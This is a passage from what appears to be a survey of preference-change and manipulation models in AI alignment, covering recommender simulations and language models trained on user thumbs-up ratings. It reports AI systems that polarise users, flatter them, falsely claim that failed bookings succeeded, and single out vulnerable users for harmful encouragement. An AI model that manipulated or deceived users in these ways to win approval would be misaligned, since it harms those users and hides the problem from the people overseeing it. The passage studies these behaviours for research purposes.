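In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice that will change them should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. He proposes that people should choose these weights themselves. He separates local utilities, which express what someone values at one time, from global utilities, which also give weight to their selves at other times and should guide decisions.

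The payoff table contains local scores, so Bob and Diana can share a table and still have different global utilities. If tired Diana gives equal weight to her tired and energised selves, a nudge scores 0 and no nudge scores −45, so she approves of the nudge while still on the couch. If natural Bob gives 0.9 to his natural self and 0.1 to the conspiracy theorist he might become, a video scores −80 and being left alone scores −1, so he refuses (own arithmetic). This doesn't refute the identification argument, because the table doesn't include the weights. It does suggest that a designer could ask people how they weight their different selves.

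Pettigrew's proposal still has three problems. Carroll and colleagues doubt that weights and utilities can be cleanly separated, since natural Bob's −100 may already include how much he cares about the contentment of a future conspiracy theorist. It is also unclear how people should choose the weights. And if people reconsider the weights at each decision, their plans can become inconsistent. For example, influenced Bob may well give himself a weight of 0.9, and he would then cancel natural Bob's plan. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who had argued that choices that change the self have no rational basis, was not persuaded by the proposal.

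Paul and Pettigrew also disagree about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. The conspiracy feed passes this test because Bob likes the videos once they have influenced him. Pettigrew (2022) objects that the nudge may have manipulated the person's later judgement, and requires the person to agree both before and after. If agreement is judged by global utilities, Diana's nudge passes Pettigrew's test provided her energised self also weights both selves equally, but Bob's videos fail.

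Carroll and colleagues describe their unanimity test as a generalisation of Pettigrew's to policies with many steps. It is also stricter, because it requires agreement from every reachable evaluator, not only those who exist before and after the change. Pettigrew's test would allow the gardening videos, since natural Bob and gardener Bob both want them and influenced Bob never exists (own inference).

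### Lock-in and self-defeating help in the older models

Most of the older models cannot represent lock-in. In a non-stationary MDP with exogenous change, Bob's tastes change whatever the system does, so optimizing an outdated reward function can only satisfy wishes he no longer has. A multi-objective model shows how much natural Bob loses from the videos, but not that Bob would have recovered without them. Strotz's committed planner locks only the later self's options, so a person who arranged a locked deposit may still want the money on day 1, whereas influenced Bob doesn't want to be released.

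Lock-in occurs in the models where actions change the reward. The heavy drinker with a three-day horizon keeps drinking because stopping hurts too much at first. The TI-considering robot of Everitt and colleagues deliberately locks in its reward function by taking a detour around the user. The robot is wrong by the standard of the user's intention, which is fixed in that model. For Bob, the objection has to rest on the scores of natural Bob, which the dynamic-reward MDP keeps even while he is absent (own inference).

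The help in Derek's case defeats itself because it produces a person who rejects it. Non-stationary and time-inconsistent models can represent a later self who rejects an earlier plan, but that self would have appeared whether or not anyone had helped. A multi-objective model represents ambitious Derek's 30 and unhappy Derek's −30 as a standing conflict between two parties, although the encouragement created one of them.

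Von Weizsäcker's theory comes closest. Derek wants to be a poet only while he isn't one, like someone who prefers coffee when used to tea and tea when used to coffee. His preferences are therefore not adaptive, and no fixed ranking of the two lives fits them. Bob's preferences are adaptive, which makes him easy to lock in (own inference).

An ordinary MDP with Derek's condition in the state also leads to a sensible policy. Always encouraging him totals −30 by the scores he gives at the time, so the assistant should leave him alone. But that model omits the score of 30 that ambitious Derek would give the same life, which is why anyone thought encouragement would help him.

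## Simulations, language-model experiments and newer models, 2022 to 2026

Bob's and Derek's cases are thought experiments. Real training might never produce a system that gets more reward by changing people, and real people might be harder to change. Most researchers who have tested whether this happens used simulated users, because they can read a simulated user's preferences directly.

A system can win approval by changing a person's tastes (how they score the same options), by changing their beliefs, or by flattering them. The dynamic-reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues combines tastes and beliefs in θ, but the difference matters in practice because accurate information can correct a false belief and may not reverse a changed taste. Flattery need not change either, since the person already liked hearing what the system tells them.

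### Recommenders trained on simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences are angles on a circle. At each step, a recommender offers a list of items and the user picks one, usually one that suits their present preferences. The user's preferences then change according to an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences. Users move towards tastes that the items they expect to see would satisfy, while trying not to do too badly by their present tastes.

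All the users start near 130°. The simulation makes users near 80° and 270° choose less randomly, and a recommender can get more engagement from predictable users. The researchers trained a myopic recommender to maximise immediate engagement and a reinforcement learning (RL) recommender to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a penalised RL recommender, whose objective also scores the same items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

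| Preferences that score the items | Myopic | RL | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one (own arithmetic) by driving users away from their initial preferences and into one small region of the circle. Judged by those initial preferences, its recommendations had about zero value. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

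The first three rows closely match the real-time, initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives, and the penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of these objectives (own inference). Its lead in the last row therefore depends on the designer's decision to count all three. A designer who counts only the first row would pick the RL recommender.

This simulation does show a changed θ, because the researchers could read the users' preferences at every step. But they wrote the rule for how those preferences change, and they acknowledge choosing a set-up in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment is good evidence that a learner will find a way to get more reward by changing users' preferences if one exists, but it doesn't show whether real people's preferences can be changed this way.

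The same paper tried to forecast a recommender's effects before deployment. A neural network learned from 7,500 runs of lists and choices, without seeing any preferences, and then predicted how preferences would change under other recommenders. It ranked the recommenders correctly but forecast about twice the true score for the worst one. This was an RL recommender trained against the network's own simulated users, with a forecast summed score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. The penalised version had a forecast score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52.

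#### Polarising a user to get more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a smaller simulation. At each of 30 steps, a recommender shows the user a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and a click counts as reward. The "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for these sources. Showing users posts from the opposing side gradually makes them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect from studies of social media users, but greatly simplified it.

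The experiment used Q-learning without a neural network, because that algorithm provably converges to the best policy and so would find a tampering strategy if one earned more reward. For the two left-wing users, the learned policy showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the run, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although the user seldom clicked on them. It then exploited the stronger partisanship it had created. The policy exploited polarisation for every user except the centrist.

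Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75, and the other chances stay the same. If we treat the chance of a click as the user's score for a post, the expected totals are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Plan | Clicks the recommender gets | Total by the initial user's scores | Total by the polarised user's scores |
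|---|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing posts | 12.0 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 8 right-wing posts, then 22 left-wing ones | 17.3 | 9.6 | 17.3 |

The initial user and the polarised user both prefer the plan without right-wing posts, but the recommender gets more clicks from the plan with them. This is influence that every evaluator rejects. The earlier example of it used invented scores, whereas here a standard algorithm found such a policy by itself, though in an environment designed to allow it.

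Kasirzadeh and Evans describe tampering with the user as tampering with the transitions, not as changing the reward. In their model, the reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into points, and the user's opinions affect how likely clicks are. The recommender's problem is then an ordinary MDP with a hidden user state, although filling in the two right-hand columns of the table still requires the scores of absent evaluators (own inference).

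Their definition of tampering also differs from the definition of influence in the dynamic-reward MDP, which depends on what happens to the person and not on what the training exploited. A recommender exploits tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A myopic feed that keeps showing videos to influenced Bob would learn the same policy if the videos had no effect on him, so it doesn't exploit tampering. It does influence him by the other definition, because he would have recovered without it (own inference).

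Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that most of the remedies Everitt and colleagues proposed for reward tampering don't carry over to recommender systems. Those remedies require that the hidden parameter carry no information about the next state, but a recommender learns from clicks, which depend on the user's opinions. The TI-ignoring agent could carry over if the designer rewarded it for the engagement predicted by a model of the user. But if the user became interested in politics for their own reasons, the system would keep following an outdated model.

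### Chatbots trained for a thumbs-up

Language models can be a more direct test, since they talk to the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this cycle until approval stopped rising.

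They used 128,000 opening situations of four types. The last column below is an interpretation of each type and not the paper's own classification.

| Situation | What the model learned to do | What changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk, one turn | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user already felt drawn to | Nothing that the experiment measured: flattery |
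| Political questions, one turn | Agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme | Nothing that the experiment measured: flattery |
| Booking a trip, two turns | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, act as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip | A belief about the booking |
| Advice on a risky act, two turns | Leave out the harms, so that more users went ahead | The user's behaviour, and then their mood |

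Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and became more extreme. In the booking case, the user can't see that the booking tool has failed. The user wants a ticket both before and after the lie, so one fixed reward function describes them, and only their information is wrong.

The advice case comes closest to a changed θ. For example, a user is unsure whether to try smoking. If they try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. A simpler description keeps the user's reward function fixed and records in the state that they have smoked. Telling the two descriptions apart would require asking the same user to rate the same act before and after they try smoking (own inference).

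#### Finding the vulnerable few

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they approve of harmful encouragement. The description of the opening situation hinted at who was gameable, for example by implying that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

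An example with invented numbers illustrates why a small share of gameable users is enough (own arithmetic). Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Advise everyone soundly | 79.0% |
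| Encourage gameable users, advise the rest soundly | 80.2% |

If the model can tell gameable users from the rest, the 98% who are not gameable do nothing to protect the 2% who are. The harmful policy raises average approval by only 1.2 points, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice it. Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also failed to reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original one.

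Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy case, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking case, however, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This kind of persuasion is harder to detect because it need not contain a false statement.

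The researchers also let a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of intent, but it suggests that asking a system why it influenced somebody would be a poor check.

#### Whole conversations

The 2024 theorem about long horizons concerns rewards that arrive after the person has changed, and conversations of one or two turns leave little time for that. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the shorter runs. They attribute this to the optimisation method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. Because the longer training was unstable, the prediction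 about long conversations remains untested. The harmful behaviour they did find fits the other half of the analysis, that systems can have reasons to influence people even at a horizon of one or two steps.

They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't peculiar to one model. But none of the experiments involved real users. The feedback came from language models told how to react, so the results would carry over to real users only if at least a few of them react that way.

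### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI unintentionally provided a real example on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

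According to the post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

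This supports the simulations' most modest findings, that user ratings can reward agreement and that average approval can hide the problem. It is evidence of flattery, but the update was public for only a few days, and OpenAI's account does not compare users' preferences or beliefs before and after. OpenAI also described user ratings as one of several causes, so the case doesn't isolate their effect as a controlled experiment would.

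### What experiments with people have measured

Several experiments with real people have found changes, though mostly not in preferences. *Constructive Alignment* cites one that altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US elections, people who gave up Facebook followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The dynamic-reward MDP includes emotions in θ, so the first result is a change in θ in that broad sense. The second could reflect changes in beliefs, tastes or both. Because the second study compared using Facebook with not using it, it also can't separate the effects of the recommender from those of friends' posts.

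Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on human feedback and found that the models became better at misleading the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. The judges acquired false beliefs about which answers were correct, but nothing suggests that they stopped wanting correct answers.

Psychologists have better evidence that people's evaluations can change. According to *Constructive Alignment*, people who have made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. In those experiments, the person's own choice caused the change. A feed that controls which options a person can choose from might change their evaluations through the same mechanism (own inference).

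To test convincingly whether θ has changed, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different systems for weeks or months, have them rate the same items before and after, and separately check what they believed (own inference). They would also need a control group that answered the same questions, because the questions can have effects of their own. In a classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when its results were given as survival rates rather than as equivalent death rates.

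### A fixed reward that the person is still discovering

Two newer models explain changing behaviour without any change in the reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models someone who is still finding out what they like. A film viewer, for example, might try several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer's reward function, R*, stays the same and only their knowledge of it improves, but their behaviour in January and in March would suggest two values of θ.

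In the model, the learner acts and sees the rewards. A predictor sees only the actions and tries to work out R*. How well it can do depends on how the learner learns. A "no-regret" learner's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. In the version without states, the predictor can guess that the learner's last action was the best one. Each guess is as good as the action it copies, so the predictor's total shortfall is at most the learner's plus 1 for the first step.

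The predictor can't learn much else from such a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a small error for the whole reward function. A viewer who has settled on thrillers no longer provides any evidence about whether they prefer comedies to documentaries (own example).

The other type of learner never becomes perfectly consistent. They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is their current estimate of its reward and β sets how consistently they choose. As their estimate approaches R* over time, the predictor can recover the reward function up to a constant by matching the choice frequencies. If β = 1 and the viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, the estimate puts thrillers above comedies by ln 2, or 0.69, and comedies above documentaries by ln 3, or 1.10 (own arithmetic). The viewer's early experiments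 distort these figures, but less so as the record grows.

If Bob starts to enjoy conspiracy videos, the model would imply that he was wrong about himself before, and that influenced Bob knows better than natural Bob. Treating change as learning therefore means trusting the later self over the earlier one (own inference). That is reasonable when a viewer discovers a liking for thrillers, but it would also excuse a system that creates a taste. The model avoids this problem because its predictor cannot act. A real recommender decides which genres viewers try, so it could affect what they learn and whether they learn it.

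### A fixed reward and a changing belief about the agent

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) attribute the variation in preferences to what evaluators believe about the system they are rating. Their example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road far from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, while someone with the same wishes who expects mistakes will prefer the long one.

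The standard models assume that evaluators judge what happened, or that they judge actions as if the agent would behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace that optimal behaviour with π_belief, the policy that the evaluator expects the trained agent to follow. The probability that an evaluator prefers run σ⁺ to run σ⁻ is

$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)+\exp\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}$$

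Here A measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in that state, and α sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better run. In an example with α = 1, arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, an accident is worth −1 and taking the safe road is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks the car has a 90% chance of arriving by the cliff road values that road at 0.8 and prefers it to the safe road with a probability of 69%. One who thinks the chance is 40% values it at −0.2 and prefers it with a probability of 45% (own arithmetic).

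A study with human evaluators used priming to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, and their preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This is clear evidence that beliefs can change ratings while the reward function in the model stays the same. A method that ignored beliefs would assign two reward functions to one person. Under the informal definition that Carroll and colleagues use, θ would have changed (own inference).

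Because the reward is fixed, Dandekar and colleagues can define the best belief as the one whose labels lead to the best trained policy. In their synthetic experiments, assuming a perfect agent was often not the best belief, and performance was typically highest when the belief was closest to their ideal. The experimenters primed the evaluators in this study, but evaluators may instead form their beliefs by watching the agent, so an agent that appeared more competent than it was could win better ratings (own inference). The remedy would be to give evaluators accurate information, which would not require choosing between an earlier and a later self.

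### Limits on preferences and beliefs together

*Constructive Alignment* treats preferences as changeable and separates them from beliefs and from the design of the interaction. Some of the limits it places on the system address cases that have identical payoff tables and so could not be distinguished by those tables alone.

Its rule on epistemic integrity requires that the expected factual error in each belief that shapes preferences not grow from one step to the next. The rule forbids Bob's videos if they falsely claim that the water is poisoned. A trainer who encourages Diana with accurate statements about exercise satisfies it, although Diana's scores are the same as Bob's (own inference). The rule also forbids the chatbot's lie about the booking, but probably not the question about the weather in New York. A feed that chose only true stories in order to make Bob angry would also satisfy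 the rule (own example).

Another rule limits how far the system may move someone's preferences. It compares the expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here d is a distance measure. One limit applies to Δ at each step, and another to its sum over the run. Unlike the constraint in constrained real-time reward, the rule permits some influence. Suppose natural Bob counts as 0, influenced Bob counts as 1, and the baseline leaves him alone. A limit of 0.1 per step then lets the system show him a video with a probability of up to 10% each time (own arithmetic).

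Because the rule compares averages, it can miss a change completely. Suppose θ is a position on a left-to-right scale, and a feed pushes half of its users to each extreme. The average does not change, so Δ is zero even though the feed has changed every user (own example). A designer could avoid this by comparing whole distributions or by applying the limit to each user.

For teaching, *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the baseline instead of inaction. A child who comes to enjoy reading with an AI tutor then counts as influenced only to the extent that a human tutor would have had a different effect. This removes much of the excessive caution of the earlier objectives, though the result still depends on the choice of baseline. The paper acknowledges that a baseline without intervention is suitable for preventing manipulation, but not when people are already on a harmful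 path, such as addiction.

The newer models answer the four questions about any model of changing goals differently from the dynamic-reward MDP (own comparison).

| Question | Dynamic-reward MDP | *Constructive Alignment* | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Dandekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reward function vary? | Yes, with θ | Preferences vary in several layers; the target is the person's true well-being | No, only the person's knowledge of it | No, only beliefs about the agent |
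| Can the agent's actions move it? | Yes | Yes, and so can the interaction design | No, the predictor only watches | No; the experimenters changed the beliefs |
| How many evaluators can score one step? | Every reachable one | None separately; one well-being score covers the run, and the final self can object | One | One, who may label it differently under another belief |
| Who chooses the objective? | The designer, through U | Designers, through the limits and the baseline | The fixed reward settles it | The fixed reward settles it |

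The two models with a fixed reward assume that a single standard exists. This avoids the hardest question, though the assumption is plausible for film genres and for cars on a cliff road. *Constructive Alignment* does not assume a single standard for preferences, but its target, well-being over the whole run, is also a single quantity, and nobody can observe it. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the distance measures, tolerances and baseline for later work.

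Separating preferences from beliefs also makes both harder to estimate. When Bob clicks on a video about poisoned water, he may believe it, enjoy it or be curious about a genre he has never tried. A system that records only clicks can fit any of these explanations to the click (own inference). To tell them apart, it would have to ask him, or show him that the water is safe and check whether he keeps watching.
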